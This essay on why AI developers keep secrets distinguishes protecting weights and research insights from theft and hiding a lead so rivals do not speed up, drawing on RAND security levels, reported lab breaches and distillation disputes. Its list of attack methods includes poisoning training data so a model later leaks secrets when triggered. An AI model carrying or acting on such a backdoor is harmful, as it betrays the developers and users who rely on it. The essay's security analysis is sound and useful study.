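# Secrecy against theft and secrecy to avoid alarming rivals in AI development

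## What AI developers hide, and two reasons for hiding it

The companies and governments that develop advanced AI keep much of their work secret, including trained models, training methods and the details of their computing budgets. They sometimes say nothing for months about how capable their newest systems are. Rivals are a large part of the reason. A rival might steal something useful, such as a copy of a model, or it might learn that it has fallen behind and respond by spending more and moving faster.

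Secrecy against theft means withholding whatever would let a rival reproduce or use an AI system. Secrecy against alarm means hiding the existence or size of a lead so that a rival does not speed up in response. A developer can practise either without the other. It can reveal exactly how good its new model is while keeping the model itself secure, or hide its lead while leaving its servers easy to hack. The two are easily confused because both involve telling staff not to talk, but a proposal to classify AI research or lock down laboratories may serve one purpose and do nothing for the other.

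### What there is to hide

The most obvious thing to guard is the model itself. A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND, an American research organisation, described them in a 2024 report as the "learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities of an AI model". Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model without knowing how the developer trained it.

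A rival can also benefit from a model without access to its file. In distillation, it sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. In an April 2026 memorandum quoted by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the White House science office accused foreign entities, mostly based in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. That month, Toner (2026) warned the US Senate Judiciary Committee against putting too much weight on distillation. She pointed out that Chinese scientists do original work, and that hackers and insiders could also steal models, algorithmic secrets, training datasets and hardware.

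Knowing how to build the next model may be worth more than a copy of the last one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some apply before or during training (a new architecture, a better way to clean data), some to a finished model (fine-tuning it on human ratings of its answers), and some only while the model is running. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A thief who steals a weights file gets one model that can be used at once. A stolen insight is not a working model and is worth little to someone without chips, data and engineers, but a thief who has those can apply it to model after model.

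Insights are also harder to secure, because they sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that developers increasingly leave insights unpublished for commercial reasons, and that protecting them is probably more neglected than protecting weights.

The other secrets are facts about the developer: how much computing power and money it commits, how capable its best model is, what it plans to train or release, and, at the extreme, whether a project exists. A developer hides many of these facts at once when it has an undisclosed model, one it uses internally but has not announced. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers three to nine months as a guess at the usual gap between when a frontier capability first exists and when it is announced. Companies certainly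 have internal models that outsiders rarely see. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator, obtained access to the most capable ones at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

"Internal" does not always mean "undisclosed", though. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed if a laboratory uses it for privileged tasks such as AI research or generating training data, even when the public can use it too.

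### From whom

A developer may want to keep secrets from a rival firm, a rival state, its own government or the public, and its motives vary with the audience. The AI Futures Project essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task) predicts that the leaders of an AGI project would fear a public backlash and competitors racing harder to catch up. It says they might also privately fear being shut down. Only the fear about competitors is alarm in the sense used here.

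The essay's historical parallel is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Its leaders kept it secret from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would cut off the money, but the secret leaked to the Soviet Union.

Developers can also disclose more to some audiences than to others. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave the evaluator METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and published a redacted one, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). California's law SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public is the hardest audience to inform separately, because rivals can read whatever is published. The public also can't examine a model that stays inside the company. *Internal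 Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) stresses that such models still matter to outsiders, because companies use their best internal systems to speed up research on later public models.

### Means, motive and a two-part test

Theft gives a rival the means to catch up. Alarm gives it the motive. Two questions help to establish which of these a particular secret guards against:

1. Would the secret still be worth keeping if the rival could copy nothing?
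2. Would it still be worth keeping if the rival were already at full effort?

A yes to the first question suggests that the secrecy is meant to avoid alarming rivals, because the question rules out theft. A yes to the second suggests that it is meant to prevent theft, because news of a lead cannot speed up a rival that is already going as fast as it can. "Copy" here includes working out a training method from a company's published results, which may be legal but gives a rival the same knowledge as stealing it would.

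| What the developer hides | Worth hiding if the rival could copy nothing? | Worth hiding if the rival were at full effort? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | Yes | Theft |
| Access to a model's answers | No | Yes | Theft |
| Algorithmic insights | No | Yes | Theft |
| Training data | No | Yes | Theft |
| Compute and budget | Yes | Somewhat: they hint at strategy | Alarm |
| Capability level | Yes | Somewhat: it shows what is possible | Alarm |
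| Plans and timelines | Yes | Somewhat: they hint at strategy | Alarm |
| Existence of a project | Yes | Somewhat: it tells spies where to look | Alarm |

The distinction is less clear for the "somewhat" entries. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated data hazards, in which specific details such as a weapon blueprint are dangerous, from idea hazards, in which a general idea does harm even without details. He observed that merely showing something is possible sometimes makes others more likely to replicate it. An impressive test score can therefore spare a rival some wasted search as well as alarm it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, as an example of a concept that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer.

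Charnock and colleagues describe how both worries could arise if a developer published the share of its computing power that goes to internal models. The figure could expose the developer's research strategy. A sudden rise could also make competitors feel compelled to speed up their own internal research, even if they learned nothing about how to do it. The paper says developers can manage most such risks, for instance by publishing only a high-level summary and sending the sensitive figures to regulators, but it treats the pressure on competitors as a separate drawback.

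Developers do not always specify why they keep information secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That description could cover a training technique that rivals might copy or a graph that might alarm them. The redactions look more like secrecy against theft, since METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and a company worried mainly about alarm would presumably have withheld those first. But this is an inference from what METR could share, and some of the redacted evidence may have concerned the size of Anthropic's lead.

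### How theft and alarm shorten a lead

A toy example makes the difference easier to see. Let *W* be the work that a rival still has to do to reach the leader's present level, measured in months at its normal speed, and let *v* be its actual speed, with normal speed equal to 1. The time it needs to catch up is then

*T* = *W* / *v*

Suppose that *W* is 12. At normal speed the rival needs 12 months.

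| What happens | *W* | *v* | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing leaks | 12 | 1 | 12 months |
| Stolen insights halve the remaining work | 6 | 1 | 6 months |
| Alarm doubles the rival's speed | 12 | 2 | 6 months |
| Both | 6 | 2 | 3 months |

Theft reduces *W*, while alarm raises *v*. In this example both shorten the lead by the same amount, so a leader who looked only at the lead could not tell which had occurred. Each of the test's two questions corresponds to holding one variable fixed. If the rival can copy nothing, *W* stays at 12, and exposing the lead shortens it by 6 months. If the rival is already at double speed and can go no faster, *T* starts at 6, and the theft reduces it by 3.

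Suppose that exposing a secret would do both things at once. Keeping it saves the leader 9 months, the difference between 12 and 3. Suppose also that keeping it slows the leader's own work so much that it is worthwhile only if it saves at least 7 months. The answer to each question is then no, because one reason accounts for only 6 months and the other for only 3. The secret is still worth keeping, because together they account for 9. Answering no to both questions therefore means only that neither reason justifies the secret alone.

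A rival can also be partway to full effort. If it already works at 1.5 times its normal speed and can reach at most 2 times, it needs 8 months, and alarm can shorten that by only 2. Alarm also takes time to speed up a rival's work. If new money takes four months to turn into working chips and trained staff, a rival starting at normal speed stays there for those 4 months, then does the remaining 8 months' worth of work at double speed, so *T* is 8 months instead of 6.

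Stolen weights are an extreme case. A rival with the chips to run them can match that model with almost no further work, but it learns much less about how to build the next one.

*W* and *v* are linked in practice, although the example treats them as independent. A government that learns it is 12 months behind may spend some of its new money on spies as well as laboratories, in which case alarm leads to theft and *T* moves toward 3. Theft can also cause alarm, since a spy who steals a training method will probably also get some idea of how far ahead its owner is.

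### Bostrom's forms of openness

Bostrom drew part of this distinction in 2017 in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, where he argued that a developer can be open about its source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, and that the right policy may differ for each.

Bostrom's main objection to openness concerns science and source code. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the race becomes closer. Suppose making an advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished. In a tight race, a team that stops to do that work may lose its lead to a less careful one. In the toy example, publication lowers *W* for everybody, as theft would for one rival. He adds that the objection is weaker for work published long before the critical stage, because it would have spread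 by then anyway. He regards data as similar to science and code in many ways, though many datasets suit only one application and do little for research.

He is much more favorable to other kinds of disclosure. Openness about safety techniques seems to him "unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much else. He also generally welcomes openness about goals and governance, because competitors who expect to gain from a rival's success have less reason to race. Disclosure can therefore lower *v* as well as raise it.

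Bostrom's view of openness about capabilities is mixed. Knowing what AI can do, and what its developers expect next, helps society to oversee it and adapt. It also helps a government see when and where to step in, which makes nationalisation more likely. But Bostrom notes that in one simple model greater transparency about capabilities would be expected to make the race worse, "even if it reveals no information that helps AI design". In that model, the answer to the first question of the test is yes. The speed-up he has in mind need not involve extra spending, because competitors may accept more danger to go faster, so *v* can rise when a laboratory skips its safety work.

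Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, grouped the items on Bostrom's list into technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, timelines). These categories roughly match what developers would hide to prevent theft and what they would hide to avoid alarming rivals. But she summarised Bostrom as finding openness about strategic information likely beneficial in both the short and the long term. This leaves out his reservation about openness on capabilities, which is where the case for secrecy to avoid alarming rivals has to be made.

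A developer can be open about some things and secret about others. The AI Futures Project essay proposes telling the public what the latest systems can do and letting outside scientists study them, while keeping the weights from terrorists. Anthropic did part of this with its Mythos model in 2026. Charnock and colleagues record that, before releasing the model, the company published detailed benchmark results and disclosed a significant leap in its cyber capabilities. Competitors could therefore read about the advance before they could use the model.

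## Secrecy against theft

A thief can copy an AI developer's weights, steal its algorithmic insights or distil a model the developer offers to the public. Weights are stored on servers, insights are held largely by people, and anyone with an account can collect the answers needed for distillation, so protecting against one kind of theft does little to prevent the others.

### What a thief can take, and how

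RAND's 2024 report singled out weights for protection partly because they are the product of all the expensive work of building a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids these costs but still has to know the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the file. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

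Weights are also easier to guard than most of a developer's secrets. The file for a leading model takes up terabytes, so a watchful security team has some chance of noticing an attempt to copy it. Few staff need to read the whole file, because they can use the model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it. But a commercial model has to stay online for customers, so the developer can't disconnect the machines that hold it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

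Algorithmic insights can leak in much smaller pieces. An engineer can carry an architecture out of the building in their head, as the Soviet Union's atomic spies did with bomb designs. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said the idea behind the transformer, the design used in most modern language models, was compact enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, including six they added specifically for insights. Five of the six involve people or observation: former employees, conversations that coax an expert into saying too much, surveillance from inside the building, surveillance from outside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The sixth is planting material in a model's training data so that the model later reveals secrets when triggered.

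Distillation differs from both because the developer itself supplies the model's answers. Better server security doesn't stop a customer from paying for a million replies and training another model on them. The developer can restrict who gets an account, watch for suspicious bulk use or hide the model's reasoning, but these measures also inconvenience honest customers. It can also keep the model in-house so that outsiders can't query it to distil it.

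### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale groups attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and defines a security level to match each class. The 2024 report applied the scale to model weights. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to insights, which require further measures beyond those for weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and the table's last column lists only some of what each level adds.

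| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation | Some measures added for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection; private copies of AI models for internal tests |
| SL2 | Professionals trying their luck | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices and messages; need-to-know sharing; exit procedures for leavers |
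| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Formal compartments; no personal devices for research; screening of new staff; monitoring for odd behaviour |
| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Research networks cut off from the internet; soundproof and radio-shielded rooms; travel rules; review of publications |
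| SL5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Cleared staff; no remote work; on-site living quarters; nobody in more than one top compartment |

Insiders are hard to place in this scheme. A disgruntled senior researcher has far less money than a criminal syndicate but starts with extensive access. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

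The largest practical gap is between levels 3 and 4. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind level 4 is meant to stop. A developer at level 3 is therefore exposed to attacks that foreign intelligence agencies carry out routinely, and a state could break in without making AI a national priority. RAND describes levels 1 to 4 as likely to stop the attackers they are designed for, but says only that someone "could plausibly" claim the same of level 5.

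These ratings are based more on expert judgement than on measured rates of break-ins. For the insights report, 20 specialists in AI and security judged how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker, ten of them at a workshop in May 2025 and ten remotely. They agreed on levels 1 and 2, which are mostly ordinary good practice, but disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly thought them essential for defending against states. Each group may be generalising from the attacks it knows best.

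### Why insights resist centralisation

RAND's rules for model weights keep them on servers and off laptops from level 2 upwards, which prevents a whole class of attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues could not write an equivalent rule for ideas, which researchers carry in their heads and discuss every day. An idea that improves training may be useless until dozens of engineers know enough to apply it. Valuable ideas are no easier to protect, because some of the most important ones fit into a few sentences.

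The proposed defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing the research so that few people and few machines hold all of it. At level 2, this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. At level 3, the research is divided into named compartments with access lists and separate confidentiality agreements. At level 4, the operating system enforces the boundaries and encryption separates the compartments. If a foreign intelligence service gets an agent hired at this level, the agent should learn about only one area of research.

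This arrangement suits AI research badly because progress often comes from someone combining ideas from several areas. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may also show an engineer material from a compartment the engineer isn't allowed to enter, so level 4 prohibits assistants that do not run locally. A developer might reasonably decide that protecting insights doesn't justify these restrictions, and protect its weights at level 4 but its insights at level 2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explicitly allow this if the developer thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights.

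### Where the laboratories stood in late 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below Rand security level 3 (SL-3) for protecting model weights (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council employee who has examined both developers' defences, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

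Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair complaint about a precise rating, because many level 3 measures can't be seen from outside, but it matters less to whether a state could get in. In its August risk report, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its safeguards. It added that no frontier developer was secure enough against them. The remaining dispute is over whether the company has fully reached level 3, and none of those quoted claims that it has reached level 4.

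The publicly known break-ins fit RAND's view that insights are more exposed than weights. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

In September 2026, three researchers in India revealed that they had hacked OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). They worked for a small security firm called Hacktron and had help from Anthropic's Claude. They gained access to a repository on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code (Deutscher, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*, 2026). Hacktron then reported the flaws to OpenAI (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic's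 Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI*, 2026). A code repository is a natural place to look for insights, but a developer would not normally keep terabytes of weights there.

Cathedral, a security startup, announced in October that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. It said they had reached salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. Some customers' contact and account details were exposed, but the company said the agents had not reached weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

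These cases don't show that the weights are safe, because Hacktron and Cathedral wanted people to know what they had done, whereas a state that had copied a weights file would keep quiet. The cases are better evidence of how little an attacker needs. Three researchers and a commercial AI model look more like RAND's level 2 attacker than like a foreign intelligence service. The December rating concerned weights, so OpenAI could be close to level 3 for those and well below it for parts of its code.

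Each level on the scale may also be getting harder to meet. RAND defined its attackers by headcount and budget in 2024, and $10,000 buys a more dangerous attack if an AI model does much of the work. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to strengthen less-resourced attackers in this way and proposes a national effort to reach the top level.

Developers have meanwhile started to worry about their own staff and visitors. In October 2026 authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights, according to TechSpot (2026), in *OpenAI employee arrested...*, and the engineer has since pleaded not guilty. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarised another *Financial Times* investigation into how companies are responding:

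- OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.
- Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own employees. It also told the newspaper that it vets staff strictly.
- Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

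In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states or competitors might pressure employees after they join. Vetting addresses the first danger, and internal monitoring addresses the second. Both resemble level 3 measures, though hiring investigators doesn't show that a company has reached that level.

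These measures can also hide a company's lead, unlike a lock on a weights file. A microphone in an executive meeting room may pick up a training method, but it may equally pick up a launch date or an estimate of how far behind the competition is. Closing a building to colleagues can likewise protect both kinds of information.

### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. The White House science office had made a similar accusation in April without naming companies.

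Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, before the advisory appeared. Reuters (2026) noted in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* that the practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Distillation is standard, as developers everywhere use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but the Chinese defense doesn't address the complaint about whose models the companies were distilling or whether they had agreed not to.

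Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both can be true, since one of several factors can still be the largest, and neither side put a number on it.

DeepSeek shows why it would be hard to measure how much distillation helps a company catch up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite its V3 and R1 models as competitive with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite using roughly a tenth of the computing power and budget. They credit this at least partly to algorithmic innovations, and they count distillation from reasoning models among these. It would take a company's training records to distinguish what it learned from the answers of another company's models from what its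 own engineers worked out. Given that uncertainty, Toner's warning against putting too much weight on distillation seems sensible, particularly as Chinese scientists' original work would have narrowed the gap anyway.

A company can't begin to distil a model until it can query it. If the leader uses a model internally for six months before release, a rival that relied entirely on distillation would always be at least six months behind the leader's best work, plus the time needed to collect answers and train on them. To get any closer, it would have to do its own research or steal the leader's unreleased work. Blocking distillation would therefore help protect only released models.

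### How much lead a theft costs

The case for secrecy against theft depends on the thief being able to use what it steals. A thief without chips can do little with a training method except sell it to someone who has them. The threat is harder to assess when a rival has some chips but far fewer than the leader.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give growth rates that allow a rough estimate. The eight-month halving time for algorithms amounts to roughly a threefold gain each year, while the computing power used to train leading models grows about fivefold. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about 15 a year. If a rival has *g* times less effective compute than the leader, and its own grows at the same rate, then it is behind by

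12 × ln(*g*) / ln(15) months

Suppose that the rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power and algorithms that are a year out of date.

| Rival's situation | *g* | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithms, a tenth of the computing power | 30 | 15 |
| Steals the leader's algorithms, still has a tenth of the computing power | 10 | 10 |
| Keeps its old algorithms, gets as much computing power as the leader | 3 | 5 |
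| Steals the algorithms and gets the computing power | 1 | 0 |

Stealing every insight the leader has would save this rival 5 of its 15 months. The other 10 come from its shortage of chips, which stolen documents would not fix. These figures are only illustrative, because the algorithmic rate comes from models no newer than 2023, some methods may work better with more computing power than the rival has, and effective compute is not the same as capability. Still, the estimate suggests that theft of insights is most damaging when the thief already has plenty of chips.

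DeepSeek, an apparent counterexample, seems to have made up for a large shortage of computing power with clever methods, but it was short of chips only in comparison with the American leaders. Analysts have put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The $5.6 million it reported for training V3 covered only the final run and left out earlier research and experiments.

A rival that steals a model's weights but has only a tenth of the leader's chips gets an equally good model but can run only about a tenth as many copies. That is a serious handicap for a company that has millions of customers or wants thousands of AI agents doing research, but it hardly matters to a criminal group that needs a few copies to write malicious software. The weights therefore deserve strong protection even from thieves who could never compete with the developer.

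Stolen insights also lose value with time. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, this can happen when something better replaces the method or when the rival discovers it independently. They think some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. If the rival would have found a method by itself in four months, stealing it saves at most four months, however important the method is. A developer may not need to keep such a method secret for longer than that.

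At the rate in the table, algorithms a year out of date need three times as much computing power for the same result, and those two years out of date need nine times as much. A single set of stolen documents therefore soon loses most of its value if the thief can't build on it. An agent who stays on staff and sends out each new method is a much bigger threat, which is a good reason to spend money on vetting and monitoring as well as more secure servers.

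Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reported Rosen's view that proper protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can see. Such measures could slow the development of new models. If they slowed the leader by 10 percent for a year, it would lose 1.2 months of work. Against a theft that would shorten the lead by 5 months, the measures would save more of the lead than they lost only if they cut the chance of that theft by more than 24 percentage points. If the rival would have discovered the same methods within a month anyway, the theft would shorten the lead by at most a month, so the measures would always lose more than they saved. Preventing criminals from misusing stolen weights is a separate benefit that could justify the measures even where protecting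 the lead does not.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the laboratories could do much more and that the government should require it. The estimate above gives her argument some support, because a company deciding for itself will consider the months it loses but may ignore the harm that stolen weights do to others.

### Announcing what a model can do

Almost none of RAND's measures require a developer to hide how capable its model is. Encrypted laptops, compartmentalized information and staff screening work just as well after the company has published its test scores. Level 4 adds reviews of staff publications and social media posts, but a reviewer can remove the details of a training method and leave the score in.

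Publishing a model's capabilities weakens security somewhat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to infer part of a model's architecture from its benchmark results, or from its answers and how quickly it gives them. Thieves can also use impressive results to decide which company to target. Neither risk seems a strong reason to keep quiet about a model that is about to go on sale, since customers will soon discover how good it is and rivals will be able to study its answers directly.

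The cryptography findings of December 2026 are a harder case. US officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. The National Security Agency warned of a "significant threat", and eight technology companies, including both developers, urged organisations to switch to newer forms of encryption as soon as possible. OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish the methods, and said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had restricted access to the findings.

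This combines secrecy against theft with a very public announcement of capability. The announcement had a clear purpose, since organisations are unlikely to replace their encryption quickly unless someone warns them it is in danger. But every foreign intelligence service also learned from it that there was a weakness to find and which two companies had found it. If the *Financial Times* ratings from the same week are right, neither company can reliably keep such a service out. A developer can safely announce a capability like this only if its security is good enough to protect the method afterwards.

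## Secrecy to avoid alarming a rival

A developer with perfect security could still have a reason to keep its lead secret, because the news might spur a rival to move faster. Secrecy prevents this only if the rival would not have sped up anyway, so this argument for secrecy depends more on guesses about other people's intentions than the argument about theft does.

### Five premises

The argument needs all of the following:

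1. The rival is not yet at full effort.
2. It would not learn of the lead anyway.
3. Learning of the lead would make it speed up, not give up.
4. Hiding the lead does not itself alarm the rival.
5. The delay is worth what the secrecy costs.

If each of the five premises independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 33 percent. This calculation slightly understates the argument's strength, because most of the premises can be partly true. A rival may have some room to speed up, and secrecy may reduce, but not eliminate, the chance that it learns of the lead. Estimating how many months the secrecy saves is more useful.

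Take the rival in the toy example, which is 12 months behind at its normal speed and could go twice as fast. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of learning of the lead if the leader is open and a 60 percent chance if the leader keeps quiet. If it learns, there is a 70 percent chance that it doubles its speed, which costs the leader 6 months, and a 10 percent chance that it loses heart and halves its speed, which gains the leader 12. Otherwise it carries on as before. The average cost of the rival learning is then

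0.7 × 6 − 0.1 × 12 = 3 months

Secrecy makes the rival 30 percentage points less likely to learn, so it saves 0.9 months. Considering only the rival's ability to double its speed would give an estimate of 6 months. If the leader's silence makes the rival suspicious, secrecy saves even less, and it is worthwhile only if it delays the leader by less time than it saves.

The leader also has to be right that it is ahead. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, warned in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that Chinese developers might privately have very good models, and that Americans were "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise.

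Formal models of races give conflicting results on premise 3. Premise 5 depends largely on what a country loses when its own officials and scientists can't examine the most capable systems. The recent history of AI is most relevant to premise 1.

### What an alarmed rival can do

People usually expect an alarmed rival to try to catch up by committing more money, chips or staff, or by making AI a higher political priority. The rival may also cut back its safety testing or spy more.

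Sabotage is different because it does not shorten *T*, the time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level, but stops the leader from moving beyond that level. This makes it attractive to a rival that has given up on catching up by ordinary means. Sabotage also complicates premise 1. A country's AI laboratories may already be working as hard as they can while its hackers have time to spare. Hiding a lead from such a country would not slow its research, but it might still prevent an attack.

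### Fear of the public at home

Besides preventing theft and avoiding alarming rivals, a third motive for secrecy is a developer's fear of its own voters, regulators or legislature. This fear would give it a reason to hide its progress even if it had no rivals.

The motives are hard to separate because a project's leaders can cite one while acting on another. The AI Futures Project essay on secret AGI projects describes a scenario in which company leaders tell the president that their technology is dangerous, that China must not get it, and that they need help with security. A president who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew would be more likely to regard the whistleblower as a traitor. The company asks for protection against theft, and the resulting secrecy also hides the project from Congress and the public.

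Knowing who is denied information helps in judging the reason for secrecy. Fear of a foreign rival is a rather weak explanation if a project withholds its test results from a small committee of legislators with security clearances. The explanation still has some merit, since each additional person could leak the results.

### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published that essay in April 2025 after keeping it in his drafts for a year. He had once accepted most of the argument for secrecy to avoid alarming rivals. He thought that openness would produce an intense race, and that the winner would be someone who neglected safety or used AGI aggressively to take power from others. He thought that announcing milestones, in particular, would make rivals "accelerate and race harder".

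He gives two reasons for changing his mind about announcements. He now expects rivals to be racing "pretty much as hard as they can regardless", which contradicts premise 1. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening whether or not the American public does, which contradicts premise 2. Either reason would be enough, because secrecy can keep a rival from speeding up only if the rival could go faster and wouldn't find out anyway.

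He also used to think of openness as a single scale, with publishing the weights and code at one end, and he had not taken the concentration of power seriously enough. He now thinks that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse a secret lead. These points are about the harms of secrecy, so they would be reasons against it even if rivals did react to news.

Kokotajlo supports his denial of premise 2 with the Soviet penetration of the Manhattan Project, and argues that publishing a safety case and a list of internal capabilities would mostly tell China things it already knew or could not use to go faster. He says much less to support his denial of premise 1, and the Soviet example doesn't help him there, because a government can know for years that it is behind and still be able to try much harder. Stalin knew about the American bomb project from his spies during the war, but he gave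 the Soviet one top priority only in August 1945, after the United States had bombed Hiroshima.

His claim is also a prediction about how rivals will behave when AGI is close, and he says he is not confident in it. If he is right, premise 1 could be true today and become false in a few years. Evidence that rivals have responded to past announcements would therefore show that they had room to speed up at the time, but it would not refute him.

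### AlphaGo and ChatGPT

A rival that acts after hearing some news might have acted anyway. The best evidence of whether the news caused the action is a plan the rival made before the news, or an insider's account of why the plan changed.

China's 2017 AI plan is the standard example of a national response. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment" in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*.

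But the Chinese government was interested in AI before either match. The State Council listed it among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015. Government agencies issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, probably too soon after Lee Sedol's defeat for AlphaGo to have prompted much of it. The 2017 plan was far more ambitious, so AlphaGo may well have raised the priority of work that had already begun. The White House had also published reports on AI policy in October 2016, and no one can say precisely how the 2017 plan would have looked without the Go matches.

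Google's reaction to ChatGPT is better evidence that a release can cause a rival to speed up. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a low-key "research preview", using a version of a model that its business customers already had. Within weeks, *The New York Times* reported, Google's managers had declared a "code red" and its chief executive had moved teams to work on a response. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. The newspaper also reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing such products.

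Google could have moved faster, then, but it was not far behind in research. Its scientists had invented the transformer, and it had announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021. Google learned from ChatGPT that the public badly wanted a chatbot and that a competitor was willing to supply one. OpenAI could have hidden this only by keeping the product off the market, not by staying quiet about the model's abilities.

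### The forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI considered the problem before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The "Acceleration" section of its *GPT-4 System Card* describes a fear that the launch would lead to a race in which safety standards declined, bad norms spread and AI arrived sooner. The company recruited forecasters with good track records and asked them how the release's timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect this risk.

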